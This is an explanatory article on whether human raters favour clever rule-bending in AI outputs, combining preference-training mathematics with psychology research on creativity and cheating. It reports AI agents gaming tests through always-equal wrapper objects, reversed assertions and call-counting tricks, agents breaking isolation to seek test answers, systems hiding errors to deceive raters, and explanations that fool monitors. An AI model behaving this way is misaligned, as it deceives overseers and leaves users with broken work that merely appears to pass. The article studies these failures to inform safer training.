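# Do human evaluators reward clever rule-bending in the outputs they rate?

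## What clever rule-bending is and how people's ratings train AI systems

Companies that build AI systems rely on people's judgments to train and test them. Raters record which of two outputs they prefer, or how good a single output is, and developers then adjust the system towards what the raters favoured. Training can therefore pass on biases in the ratings to the system. One suspected bias is towards clever rule-bending, which means getting a result in an ingenious way that breaks a rule, or that follows the rule's wording but defeats its purpose. If people enjoy ingenuity, raters may forgive a clever breach more readily than a clumsy one, or even prefer it to honest work. Training could then make such breaches more common.

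Suppose a shop's program adds sales tax to prices. Programmers check such code with tests, short scripts that run the code on a known input and compare the answer with the expected one. Three tests fail because the program rounds amounts wrongly. The shop tells an AI agent, a language model that can edit files and run commands, to make the tests pass without modifying them.

The agent might find and correct the rounding error, or tell the shop that it couldn't find the cause and that the three tests still fail. Both responses are honest. It might instead delete the three tests, or leave the arithmetic wrong and wrap each price in a special object that counts as equal to anything, so that every comparison in every test succeeds. After either the deletion or the rigged comparison, no test fails, but customers still pay the wrong tax.

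*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) documents agents doing these things. It uses tasks from two established coding benchmarks, with the tests altered to contradict the written specification. The agents had instructions to follow the specification and leave the tests alone, so any pass meant the agent had broken them. Faced with a test that required one error code to equal two different strings, GPT-5, then OpenAI's leading model, wrote a wrapper class that compared equal to any string. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 made a function count its own calls and return a different answer on the second. On another task, it reversed what the test asserted and added a comment to justify the change. GPT-5 cheated to pass 54% of the larger tasks with self-contradictory tests. The figure fell to 9% when the researchers let it stop and flag the task for a human, so much of the cheating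 depended on whether the model had that option.

Those models are now old. In December 2026 the safety company Gray Swan published cheating rates for current models, based on 25 scenarios run five times each. The rates ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, with wide margins of error (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). A low rate in one setting may not carry over to another. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) tested models on hard repository problems in an environment where the answer could not leak, and nearly every model still searched for it in the project's history or across the whole file system.

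### Clever, plain and legitimate

Deleting the tests is a plain violation, which means breaking a rule openly or without ingenuity. The rigged comparison uses a loophole, a reading of a rule or request that fits its words but not what its author meant. The agent left the tests unmodified, as the shop had instructed. Zhong and colleagues make the same distinction between test editing and "creative workarounds" that technically obey the instruction.

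*Blind Refusal* (2026), a study of how language models handle requests to get round rules, sorts breaches by whether they violate a rule's letter, its spirit or both. A company that buries material risks in dense footnotes follows the letter of a disclosure rule but violates its spirit. A driver who speeds through a school zone because he is late for work violates both. An employee who takes a wheelchair user out through an "emergency only" door during a fire drill, because the accessible route is blocked, violates only the letter, and few people would consider that a bad kind of rule-bending.

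Cleverness does not require a loophole, though. Rogero (2026) recounts in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* that OpenAI agents attacked the model repository Hugging Face in July 2026, apparently to find answers to a test they were taking. The attack took considerable skill, but it broke both the letter and the spirit of the rules, because the agents were supposed to stay isolated. Someone can also misread a request by accident, which takes no cleverness. But to exploit a loophole, according to *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes* (2025), an agent must represent its own goals, infer the other party's, see that the two conflict, and notice that the instruction is ambiguous. An agent that hands over one item when the user asked for "some" has exploited a loophole only if it understood that the user wanted more.

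Whether a trick seems clever also depends partly on the rater. Gui argues that hunting for leaked answers is not a sign of intelligence but a shortcut that models learned in training environments where answers did leak. That may be right, but a rater who has never seen the trick before could still find it ingenious, and the data records the rater's impression.

Legitimate creativity serves the purpose of the task without breaking any rule. For example, the agent in the tax example might rewrite the program to work in whole pennies, so that the rounding problem never arises. Raters should reward that, so a preference for originality is not evidence of bias. To show bias, an experiment has to show that raters still favor a clever output when they know it broke a rule.

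Rule-bending is sometimes hard to tell from legitimate work because the rule itself is unclear. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026) audited the written policies behind a set of airline and retail tasks for AI agents and found 17 places where the text was ambiguous or silent, so an agent could follow a defensible reading and still lose marks. The audit uses "loophole" to mean the gap in the policy, and blames the policy's author for it. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a catalogue of cheating in software tasks from the team behind the Qwen models, includes a case that may be similarly unclear. An agent recalled that its instructions said it "DON'T have to modify the testing logic", and then created a new test file. The catalogue lists this as tampering despite a constraint, but "don't have to" can also mean that modifying the logic was unnecessary rather than forbidden.

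The US standards agency NIST counts a solution as cheating when it violates the evaluator's intent, regardless of what the model understood or the prompt forbade, because an unintended solution spoils the measurement. That definition suits a benchmark but is too broad for studying raters, who can forgive a breach only if they believe a rule existed.

### From ratings to a trained model

The most common way to collect ratings is paired comparison. A rater sees two answers to the same request and marks which is better, often on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better" that may include a tie. In other formats, raters score a single answer, for example from 1 (incorrect or unhelpful) to 5 (excellent), or mark it as pass or fail, as with the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in chat products. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes these formats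 and the steps that follow.

The comparisons make up the preference data, a record of which outputs people judged better. Developers use this data to train a reward model, which gives any answer a single score, higher for the kinds of answer that raters chose. The reward model is itself a language model, and usually starts as a copy of the one to be improved. In the last stage, the model being trained writes many answers to each request, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model being trained so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Some developers skip the reward model and train directly on the comparisons. In the standard method, no person reads the answers produced in the last stage, so the reward model has to generalize from the raters' choices to cases they never saw.

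Training data leave out much of a rater's judgment. In its early work, Anthropic asked raters to use an eight-step scale but, Lambert notes, kept only the direction of each choice for training. A rater who found the rigged comparison slightly more interesting than its rival therefore produces the same training data as one who found it far better. The data also don't include raters' reasons unless the developer asks for them. The "chosen" answer in a pair is only better than the alternative shown, and both may be wrong or dishonest.

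Reward hacking is what developers call it when a system scores well by exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing the intended task. This can happen with human ratings too. Rogero recalls an early experiment in which a simulated claw that was supposed to grasp a ball learned to hover in front of it, so that the human observer thought it had succeeded. The observer approved because the trick fooled them, not because they found it clever.

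Human ratings are also only one of several influences on a model's behavior. For mathematics and code, developers now train heavily on automatic checks such as a passing test suite, and AI models supply part of the preference data. Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI judgments in the latest models is unknown. An automatic check rewards the deleted tests and the rigged comparison equally if the suite passes, regardless of how clever they are. The cheating rates above are therefore weak evidence about human taste. They show that models produce clever violations for people to rate, but not whether people's ratings helped teach models to produce them.

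People also judge AI systems during testing. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) defines red teaming as structured testing to find flaws and vulnerabilities in AI systems, typically under controlled conditions and with the developer's cooperation. Red-team judging means deciding whether, and how seriously, such an adversarial test made a system misbehave. The judge may be a person or a second AI model, and *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) describes using a model as routine. In both cases, the verdict depends on the criteria for success. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) included these criteria in its list of questions for any red-teaming exercise, but *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) reviewed 76 papers and found that authors often took their criteria from earlier datasets, classifiers or prompts without stating them. Loose criteria leave room for a judge's taste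 to affect the verdict, and a judge may admire the ingenuity of the tester's attack as well as that of the system's response.

### Lenient treatment and outright preference

The suspicion that raters reward clever rule-bending could mean two things, one much stronger than the other. The weaker claim is lenient treatment, which means rating a clever violation above a plain one with the same result and harm. The stronger claim is outright preference, which means rating a clever violation above honest work that kept the rules. In the tax example, a lenient rater puts the rigged comparison above the deleted tests but below the honest fix. A rater with an outright preference puts the rigged comparison above the honest fix or the honest report.

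When raters compare answers in pairs, leniency towards the trick doesn't change which answer wins. A lenient rater shown the honest fix beside the rigged comparison still picks the fix, perhaps by a smaller margin, and the data usually don't record the margin. Only a rater who prefers the trick outright would pick the rigged comparison. Much the same happens in one scheme that Lambert describes, where developers collect scores and then pair the top-rated answer with a random lower-rated one. If leniency raises the rigged comparison's score from 1 to 3 while the fix scores 5, the fix is still the chosen answer.

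Leniency matters more when none of the candidate answers is honest. A rater who has to choose between the deletion and the rigged comparison will pick the rigged comparison, and the training data will record it as the better output. Such pairs should be more common on hard tasks, where honest fixes are scarce. Gui found the attempts to recover answers concentrated on the hardest problems, although Zhong and colleagues saw more cheating on the impossible versions of easy tasks. How much such pairs can change a trained model depends on the mathematics of preference training.

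A preference for the rigged comparison over the honest report is hard to interpret. The honest report comes with failing tests, so a rater may choose the trick simply because the tests pass. That would be an outright preference by the definition, even if the rater didn't admire the trick. One way to find out is to show the same rater the honest report beside the deleted tests. A rater who prefers the deletion too wants passing tests by whatever means. Only a rater who prefers the rigged comparison to the honest report, but not the deletion, has given the ingenuity any weight.

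Even then, the rater has to notice the breach. Clever violations are often hard to spot, and a person who takes one for good work is making a factual mistake. AI judges make the same mistake. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) found an AI judge highly effective at catching cheats in unambiguous cases, but the AI monitors that Zhong and colleagues tried on large multi-file tasks caught only 42% to 65% of them. One monitor passed a solution that contradicted the specification because the agent had described it as "backward compatibility". Human raters presumably fall for such explanations too. The effect on training would be just as bad, but the remedy would be better inspection, since urging raters not to be charmed by a trick wouldn't help them notice it.

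Much of the relevant research comes from psychology, where two closely related questions arise. The first is whether creative people cheat more. If they do, it would mean that they find more ways around a rule, or more excuses for getting around it, but it would not tell us how anyone rates the result. The second is whether audiences forgive creative cheats. This question bears directly on AI training because it concerns the people who judge, and someone who is scrupulous in their own conduct could still enjoy another person's clever cheating.

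Rater leniency, the tendency to give work higher scores than it deserves, is a separate matter because it occurs whether or not the work is clever. It largely cancels out in a paired comparison, because a rater who is generous to both answers still has to choose one. On a five-point scale it does some damage, because the honest fix already scores 5 and inflated scores for worse answers move closer to it. Under pass/fail grading, a lenient rater passes a rigged comparison that a stricter one would fail, which gives it the same mark as the honest fix.

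## How a small bias in ratings could change a trained model

A bias too slight to notice in any single choice by a rater can change a trained model, because training combines thousands of choices and pushes the model towards the kinds of output that raters chose more often. The size of the change depends on how training converts choices into scores and how strongly it optimizes the model for those scores.

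### From choices to scores

Most reward models use the Bradley-Terry rule, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each answer has a score r, and the chance that a rater picks answer A over answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

chance that A beats B = s(rA − rB), where s(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The function s turns a lead in score into a probability. Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance of winning, a lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, and a lead of 2 gives it 88%. Developers start from the recorded choices and look for the scores that make those choices most likely, so an answer that wins 73% of its comparisons with another ends up about 1 point ahead of it. The lead equals the natural logarithm of the odds of winning, or log-odds.

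The rule assumes that raters are inconsistent. Bramley (2007), in *Paired Comparison Methods*, traces the underlying theory to the psychologist Louis Thurstone, who proposed in the 1920s that the same object strikes a judge a little differently each time. Someone comparing two essays will therefore sometimes pick the one they would usually consider worse. Similarly, an inconsistent rater who usually ranks the trick below honest work will still choose it some of the time, and more often as they become more lenient towards it. Leniency would never change the choices of a perfectly consistent rater who ranked the trick below honest work.

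### Violations that raters miss and violations that they forgive

A rater can admire a trick only after noticing it, so missed violations need separate treatment from forgiven ones. Take the agent from the tax example, and put its rigged comparison beside an honest report that three tests still fail. Four numbers describe the choice:

- q is the visible advantage of the bent result, here that the tests pass.
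- d is the chance that the rater notices the violation.
- p is the penalty that a rater who notices takes off the score.
- c is the bonus that the same rater adds for cleverness.

A rater who misses the violation judges only what is visible, and picks the trick with chance s(q). A rater who notices picks it with chance s(q + c − p). Overall:

chance that the violation wins = (1 − d) s(q) + d s(q + c − p)

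Let q = 0.5, d = 0.3 and p = 2. Then 70% of raters don't notice the violation, and 62% of them choose the response that contains it. If the raters who do notice give no credit for cleverness, 18% of them choose that response, and it wins 49% of all comparisons. With a cleverness bonus of 0.6, the 18% rises to 29%, and the response wins 52% of all comparisons.

A rater with that bonus is lenient but doesn't prefer the trick. Raters who noticed the violation would need a bonus above 1.5 to pick the trick more often than the honest report. A bonus of only about 0.2 would have given the trick a majority among all raters, because those who missed the violation had already brought the overall split close to even. If every rater had noticed, the honest report would still win 71% of the time with a bonus of 0.6.

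These numbers are illustrative. Experiments on how people judge creative wrongdoing bear on the size of c, and studies of the errors raters overlook bear on d.

Raters can't reward cleverness they don't notice, but training can still go wrong. In *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024), Lang, Foote and colleagues analyzed raters who see only part of what a system did. In their simplest example, an assistant installs software and can hide error messages. A rater who sees a log without errors can't tell whether the assistant left the system untouched or tried the installation, failed and hid the message. If the rater assumes the more favorable explanation, the assistant learns to hide errors.

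Lang and colleagues also proved a general result for cases where the same events always look the same to raters. If training on such ratings produces less than the best behavior, the system either makes raters overestimate it, which they call deceptive inflation, or sacrifices real performance to make a good impression, or both. A rater who knew exactly how the system tended to behave could discount a clean log by the right amount, but Lang and colleagues consider that unrealistic. In the formula, a partly suspicious rater has a smaller q because they are less impressed when tests pass.

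### From scores to a trained model

When developers train the language model against the reward model, they add a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The penalty keeps the model near the kinds of answer on which the reward model learned its scores. The ideal result of this training has an exact formula, which *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) gives in one line:

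new probability of answer y is proportional to p0(y) exp(r(y) / b)

Here p0(y) is the starting model's probability of giving answer y (unrelated to the penalty p), and b is the strength of the penalty for drifting from that model. A smaller b lets the model drift further. If answers are either honest or rule-bending, the formula multiplies the odds of rule-bending by exp(lead / b), where "lead" is the rule-bending answer's score minus the honest answer's.

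Suppose the starting model bends the rules in 2% of its answers, and b = 0.1. Without the cleverness bonus, the violation wins 49% of comparisons, so its score is 0.04 below the honest report's. Dividing by 0.1 gives about −0.4, which shrinks the odds of rule-bending by about a third and lowers its rate from 2% to about 1.4%. With the bonus, the violation wins 52% of comparisons, so its score is 0.09 above the honest report's. This multiplies the odds by about 2.5 and raises the rate to about 4.8%. The bonus therefore shifts the raters' choices by three percentage points and more than triples the final rate of rule-bending.

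Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, made nearly the same calculation for a different bias, in which distressing work changes what raters prefer. In their example, a shift from 50% to 53% gives the favored answer a lead of 0.12, which would multiply its odds by 3.3 at b = 0.1. They stress that no one has measured the size of the effect in real systems.

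Changing the chance of noticing has a large effect too:

| Chance of noticing (d) | Cleverness bonus (c) | Comparisons the violation wins | Rule-bending after training, from 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0 | 49% | 1.4% |
| 0.30 | 0.6 | 52% | 4.8% |
| 0.23 | 0 | 52% | 4.6% |
| 0.60 | 0.6 | 42% | 0.09% |
| 0.30 | 2.5 | 66% | 93% |
| 0.60 | 2.5 | 69% | 98% |

Raising the chance that raters notice the trick from 0.3 to 0.6 nearly eliminates the behavior when the bonus is 0.6. But noticing more often reduces the behavior only if the penalty, p, exceeds the bonus, c. It has no effect if the two are equal, and it increases the behavior if the bonus is larger. With a bonus of 2.5 and a penalty of 2, for example, raters like the trick better when they notice it.

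The table also shows that making a trick slightly harder to spot can raise its win rate as much as raters' admiration would. If 23% of raters notice the trick instead of 30%, it wins about as often as it would with a cleverness bonus of 0.6. Ingenious violations are probably both harder to spot and more admired, and the win rate alone can't separate the two effects.

### How far the example holds

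The result depends heavily on b. At b = 0.5, the rates after training would be 1.9% without the bonus and 2.4% with it, a difference few developers would notice. Real settings vary widely: in experiments on a related problem, *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) used 0.1 when training directly on comparisons and 0.001 when training against a reward model. At 0.001, the formula would turn a 52% win rate into near-certain cheating. This is not a forecast, because real training may stop long before it reaches the ideal result the formula describes.

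The example also gives every violation the same score, though raters like some tricks much more than others. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) applies the same equations to answers that agree with a user's false belief. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual name for this kind of training.) The paper shows that when training pressure is weak, the direction of change depends on the average log-odds, so a few large losses can outweigh many narrow wins.

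If there were ten equally common kinds of trick, and nine won 60% of their comparisons with honest work while the tenth won 1%, tricks would win 54% of the time overall. Their average score would still be lower than that of honest work, so gentle training would make them slightly rarer. Strong training would make them more common, because the model could concentrate on the nine kinds that win. At b = 0.1, rule-bending would rise from 2% to about 51%.

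Shapira and colleagues tested the link between scores and behavior. For each question where a user suggested a wrong answer, they had public reward models score 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Agreement scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40% of the questions. They then had a model write several replies and kept the highest-scoring one. This selection made agreement more common on the questions where it scored higher and rarer on the others, as the theory predicts.

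Another weakness is that a mixture of raters who notice and raters who don't does not exactly fit the Bradley-Terry rule. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves that the fitted scores then depend on which answers the raters compared. In the tax example, the rigged comparison with its bonus of 0.6 scores 0.09 above the honest report when raters judge the two directly. If the data also include the deleted tests, and raters always notice the deletion, the deletion scores 1.5 below the honest report and 1.45 below the rigged comparison. Those two gaps would put the rigged comparison 0.05 below the honest report. Whether the trick scores higher than honest work can therefore depend on the mix of pairs in the data.

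Experiments confirm that training can magnify a bias, though not always by as much as one would expect from the data. In *BA-DPO*, Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) signed each answer in a dataset with a woman's or man's name and simulated 60 raters who favored women's names by about 1 point of log-odds on average. Before training, the model signed with women's and men's names equally often. After training directly on the raters' comparisons, it gave women's names a 96% probability.

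They also used judgments from real raters, who favored longer answers and formatted answers about equally, by 0.99 and 0.98 points. Training made a small model's answers 96 tokens (word fragments) longer, but the change in how often it used formatting was too small to distinguish from chance. A cleverness bonus in the ratings could likewise change the model a lot or hardly at all.

### When leniency cancels out

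If a generous rater adds the same amount g to every answer's score, comparisons between answers don't change, because (rA + g) − (rB + g) is still rA − rB. Exam researchers value paired comparison for this reason. As Bramley explains, the result depends on which of two scripts the judges think is better, not on how good they think the scripts are in absolute terms.

This works only if the rater is equally generous to all answers. A rater who is relaxed about broken rules has a smaller p, which helps only the violation, because an honest report has no broken rule to forgive. Lowering p from 2 to 1.4 changes the violation's chance of winning as much as a cleverness bonus of 0.6 does. The deleted tests can again help distinguish tolerance from admiration, since a tolerant rater will go easier on them too.

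When neither answer in a pair is honest, the bonus alone can decide which one raters favor. If raters notice both the deletion and the rigged comparison and penalize them equally, q and p cancel, and raters prefer the rigged comparison with probability s(c), which is 65% for a bonus of 0.6. At b = 0.1, training would multiply the odds of rigging rather than deleting by about 400. Training on these pairs would make the model's cheating more clever but would not directly make it more frequent.

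A rater's general generosity does affect pass-or-fail scores. Suppose a rater passes an answer with probability s(r + g), where s is the logistic function, r depends on the answer, and g is the rater's generosity. Let r be 2 for an honest fix and −1 for a violation. A rater with g = 0 passes 88% of honest fixes and 27% of violations, a gap of 61 points. A generous rater with g = 2 passes 98% of honest fixes and 73% of violations, a gap of 25 points. In a direct comparison, either rater would prefer the honest fix 95% of the time.

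Automatic answer-checkers also give pass-or-fail scores and sometimes get them wrong, so studies of them indicate how a smaller gap would affect training. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), the training signal shrinks in proportion to the gap between the pass rates for correct and incorrect answers. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) finds that errors mostly just slow learning if the gap is positive, but a negative gap reverses the direction of learning.

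By this reasoning, uniform leniency would slow a model's progress towards honest work but wouldn't push it towards cheating. Leniency towards clever violations in particular is more dangerous, because if raters passed rigged comparisons more often than honest reports of failure, training would favor rigging comparisons.

### A comparison records which answer won, but not why

Training could also spread rule-bending that no rater admires, if tricks tend to come with qualities that raters want. Hahm and colleagues, whose paper appeared at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, call the general problem alignment tampering. They note that a comparison records which output is better but not why, and that the outputs come from the model being trained. If that model's best answers tend to have some unwanted feature, raters who choose for quality also choose the feature, and the reward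 model gets no information about which of the two led to the choice.

To test this, the researchers gave a model an artificial quirk. When a request contained the words "can you", the model was about equally likely to write a helpful answer that kept mentioning AI or a poor, often harmful one that didn't. GPT-4.1 then ranked four answers to each of 5,120 requests by quality, and the researchers paired the best answer to each request with the worst. Only the best answer mentioned AI in 41% of the pairs, and only the worst did in 0.1%.

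When two answers were otherwise similar, GPT-4.1 preferred the one without the word "AI" 79% of the time, so it did not favor the word itself. Winners also mentioned AI more often than losers when 20 people judged about 1,000 requests. Only the winner mentioned AI in 36% of their pairs, and only the loser did in 1.3%.

The reward model still learned to favor the word, scoring the version with "AI" higher in 77% of closely matched pairs. Training the language model to maximize those scores raised the share of its answers that mentioned AI from 19% to nearly 100%, as did training it directly on the comparisons. The researchers repeated the experiment with nine other features, including sexist propaganda, promotion of Tesla and arguments for keeping the AI running. They had the model write several answers and kept the one with the highest score, which made all nine features more common.

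Further tests showed that the link with quality caused the effect. Picking the best of 16 answers raised the share that mentioned AI from 11% to 33% when those answers were only slightly better than the rest, but did not raise it when they were no better. Four outside reward models that scored the word itself negatively still selected more answers containing it, because those answers were better. In another test, the effect appeared when just 5% of the preference data consisted of pairs in which only the winner had the feature.

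Hahm and colleagues built the quirk into their model and leave open whether ordinary training produces anything similar. The effect was also much smaller in models without the quirk. When the researchers trained two such models against the biased reward model, the share of answers mentioning AI rose from 10% to 21% in one and from 11% to 15% in the other.

Rule-bending differs somewhat from a stray keyword, since raters who spot a violation have a reason to mark it down. But a rigged comparison comes with passing tests, much as the quirky model's good answers came with the word "AI". Training could therefore make such tricks more common even if raters gave no bonus for cleverness, so an increase in rule-bending after training is not by itself evidence that raters admire it.

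Collecting more comparisons of the same kind would not settle the question. Ferrara and colleagues prove that such data can show how raters' biases differ, but can't distinguish a bias that all raters share from a real difference in quality. If every rater favored cleverness equally, the data would look the same as if clever answers were better.

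## Experiments on whether creative people cheat more

The main evidence that creative people cheat more comes from five experiments in *The Dark Side of Creativity* (2012), by Francesca Gino, then at Harvard Business School, and Dan Ariely, then at Duke University. They suggested that creativity could lead to dishonesty by helping people find loopholes and by helping them justify what they wanted to do anyway. The experiments tested only the second idea, because participants could lie for money without any ingenuity.

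### Creative personality and creative thinking

In a preliminary survey, 99 employees of an advertising agency rated how likely they would be to pad an expense report, take office supplies home or do other questionable things. People in jobs that required more creativity said they were more likely to do these things. The correlations ranged from 0.20 to 0.46, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

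The first experiment gave 97 students three paid tasks that left room for cheating. In one, they had five minutes to search 20 grids for pairs of numbers that added up to 10. They then put their worksheets in a recycling box and reported their own scores, earning 25 cents a pair. The worksheets looked anonymous, but a small change to one grid let the researchers match each sheet to its owner. In a quiz, students copied their answers onto a sheet that already had the correct ones faintly marked, supposedly because of a photocopying mistake. In the last task, dots flashed up for a second and students said which side of a square held more. Answering "right" paid ten times as much as answering "left", whether or not the answer was correct. When a separate group of 46 people rated how wrong it was to overstate one's performance on these tasks, the average was 5.1 on a seven-point scale, so the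 students probably knew they shouldn't do it.

Gino and Ariely measured creativity by the adjectives students chose to describe themselves, how often they had done 77 creative activities, and how far they agreed with statements such as "I have a lot of creative ideas". Students who scored higher on any of these measures cheated more on every task, with correlations between 0.23 and 0.53. When the researchers combined the measures, students one standard deviation higher in creativity cheated about half a standard deviation more. Intelligence did not predict cheating. The dots task is the weakest measure of cheating of the three because, as Gino and Ariely acknowledge, people who want to see more dots on the right may really see them there.

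The second experiment tried to produce creative thinking instead of measuring it. 111 students unscrambled sentences, and about half of them were primed with sentences that mostly contained words such as "original" or "ingenious". Afterwards, 47% of the primed students solved a puzzle about attaching a candle to a wall, compared with 27% of the others. On the number grids, 49% of the primed students overstated their scores, against 27% of the others. The average overstatement was 2.7 grids for the primed students and 1.1 for the others, a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations.

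### Do creative people find better excuses?

The next two experiments tested whether creative people cheat more because they justify themselves more easily. Participants rolled a die in private and received a dollar for each dot they reported. Some rolled once. Others rolled several times, supposedly to check that the die was fair, but had to report the first roll. The extra rolls offer an excuse, because someone who has just seen a six may feel less dishonest about reporting a six. If creative people can make up their own excuses, creativity should increase cheating most among participants who rolled only once.

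The results matched that prediction. Among 145 participants, priming clearly raised the reported numbers only for those who rolled once. Among another 159 participants, creative personality predicted higher reported numbers about twice as strongly with one roll as with several (standardized coefficients of 0.56 and 0.27).

The evidence for this explanation is indirect, though, because Gino and Ariely didn't record anyone's excuses. People who rolled several times also reported higher numbers overall, so there was less room for creativity to raise their reports before they reached the maximum of six. The statistical evidence is also fragile. The tests of whether extra rolls changed the effect of creativity gave p-values of 0.046 and about 0.04, just under the usual significance cutoff of 0.05. A p-value below that cutoff means that a result at least as strong would occur less than 5% of the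 time if there were no real effect.

The fifth experiment, with 108 students, combined priming with the personality measures. Priming increased cheating only among the less creative students. The three tests of this pattern, one on the candle puzzle and two on cheating, gave p-values of 0.031, 0.047 and 0.049. A real effect tested on enough people would usually produce some much smaller values, so three results this close to the 0.05 threshold are a reason for caution.

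### Retractions and the case against Gino

Independent evidence became more important in 2023, when the journal *Psychological Science* retracted a companion paper, *Evil Genius?*, that Gino and Scott Wiltermuth had published in 2014. That paper tested the reverse claim, that cheating makes people more creative.

Data Colada, a blog on research methods, brought the problem to public attention. In one of the paper's experiments, 178 people had a chance to cheat on a virtual coin toss and then listed uses for a newspaper. The cheaters listed 8.3 uses on average, and the others 6.5. Uri Simonsohn, Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson (2023), in *Data Falsificada (Part 3)*, noticed that the rows of the dataset were sorted by whether the person had cheated and then by the number of uses. All 135 non-cheaters were in order, but 13 of the 43 cheaters were not. One row had 13 uses in a position where only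 4 or 5 would fit the order. They concluded that someone had changed the out-of-order values after sorting the data. When they replaced each of these values with one that fitted its position, the difference between cheaters and non-cheaters was no longer significant.

In 2023, Data Colada challenged *Evil Genius?* and three other papers that Gino co-wrote. The four were published in 2012, 2014, 2015 and 2020. By August 2023, journals had retracted three of them and planned to retract the fourth in September, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Embattled by Data Fraud Allegations*. *The Dark Side of Creativity* was also published in 2012 but is not one of the four.

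Carapezza (2025) reported in *In extremely rare move, Harvard revokes tenure and cuts ties* that Harvard revoked Gino's tenure in May 2025 after its investigation found that her research rested on falsified data. Gino denies falsifying or fabricating data and sued Harvard in 2023. Chavez (2026) reported in *Federal Judge Dismisses Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino's Claims, Averting Trial* that a federal judge ruled for Harvard on all eight of her claims in November 2026 but did not decide whether she had committed misconduct.

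The case is ongoing. Gino has asked the judge to revive her claim for breach of contract (Chavez and Devine Guzmán, 2026, *Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino Asks Court to Reconsider Ruling*). Harvard is also pursuing a counterclaim for defamation, alleging that Gino submitted a falsified dataset with a backdated file to defend herself. Gino denies this (Poets&Quants, 2025).

Ariely has also had a paper retracted over its data. *Psychological Science* withdrew a 2002 paper on deadlines that he co-wrote, days after Data Colada published evidence of tampering (Retraction Watch, *Procrastination study by Duke's Dan Ariely retracted*, 2026). Ariely responded that the surviving records and memories of the experiments were not enough to explain the anomalies (Ynet, *Influential Dan Ariely study retracted after researchers flag possible data manipulation*, 2026).

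None of this shows that the 2012 creativity data are wrong, but the experiments deserve little weight unless other researchers can reproduce them. It would also help to know who handled the data. Simonsohn and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, none of Gino's co-authors had helped collect the data for the studies they challenged. The Many Co-Authors project has since asked all 143 of her co-authors where the data in their joint papers came from, but it publishes their answers without checking them. Gino also co-wrote a 2017 study of how observers judge creative cheating, so it matters who collected those data too.

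### A larger experiment finds no effect

In *Creative thinking does not promote dishonesty*, Reis, Pfister and colleagues (2023) tested the idea on 450 adults online. They registered their main analysis in advance, which makes it harder to choose an analysis because it gives a significant result. They cite the 2012 paper as a finding that still stands, but note the retraction of *Evil Genius?*.

Participants thought of a number from 1 to 8, wrote it down and then saw a random number on the screen. They earned 50 pence if they said the two matched. Nobody could check an individual answer, but honest participants would report a match 12.5% of the time on average.

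Everyone played once, spent about ten minutes on one of three tasks and then played again. One group listed possible uses for a pen and a bottle, which calls for divergent thinking (producing many different ideas). Another group looked for a word that linked three others, such as "gold" for "fish", "mine" and "rush", which calls for convergent thinking (narrowing possibilities down to one answer). The last group sorted labels by a fixed rule.

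The regression results imply that reports of a match rose from about 27% before the task to 48% after it. If honest players matched at the expected rate, about 16% of participants were willing to lie before the task and 41% after it. But the researchers found no credible difference between the groups in how much lying increased. People who did well on a verbal creativity test, which asked for ten words as unrelated to each other as possible, did not lie more either.

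The researchers replaced 87 people who did badly on their assigned task, 63 of them from the word-linking group. This could have distorted the comparison, but the results barely changed when they analyzed the first 150 people in each group regardless of performance.

Reis and colleagues had 150 people per group, about three times as many as the 2012 priming experiments, so their null result is less likely to come from having too few participants to detect an effect. In Gino and Ariely's second experiment, priming multiplied the odds of cheating by about 2.6, but with so few participants the margin of error runs from about 1.2 to 5.8. According to the 2023 data, creative thinking could have at most doubled the odds of reporting a match. This comparison is rough because the two games differ. It suggests that the 2012 estimate was too high, though a small effect remains possible.

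Reis and colleagues consider other reasons for the difference. The creative tasks may have demanded more mental effort than the sorting task, which could have hidden an effect, because mental effort has made people more honest in some experiments. The priming method may also explain the difference, since studies in other fields that used scrambled sentences have failed to replicate. Disagreement about what counts as creative thinking is a less likely reason, because Gino and Ariely used the same kind of word-linking puzzle to check that their priming had worked.

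Reis and colleagues suggest that creative thinking could also affect people differently, helping some find reasons to lie and others find reasons to be honest, so that the two effects cancel out. Research by Ścigała, Schild and Zettler partly supports this. They explain in The Creativity Post's *Are Creative People More Unethical?* that they found creative people produce more and better justifications in general. If so, creativity helps people justify themselves, as Gino and Ariely argued, but does not necessarily make them less honest.

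### Why studies of creative personality disagree

Ścigała and colleagues also gave just over 1,000 people two questionnaires about their own creativity and two creativity tests. According to Reis and colleagues, people who considered themselves creative lied more in the same number-matching game, whereas people who did well on the tests lied less.

This could explain part of the 2012 result, because all of its personality measures were self-reported. Someone willing to exaggerate a score for money may also exaggerate their creativity. Exaggeration is probably not the whole explanation, since participants in the fourth experiment who described themselves as creative also solved more word-linking puzzles.

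Studies even disagree about when creative personality matters. In *The Gray Side of Creativity*, Mai, Ellis and Welsh (2015) found that it was linked to unethical behavior only when people had first been put in a creative frame of mind. In Gino and Ariely's fifth experiment, by contrast, it predicted cheating only among students who had not received the creative priming. Reis and colleagues found no link in either case.

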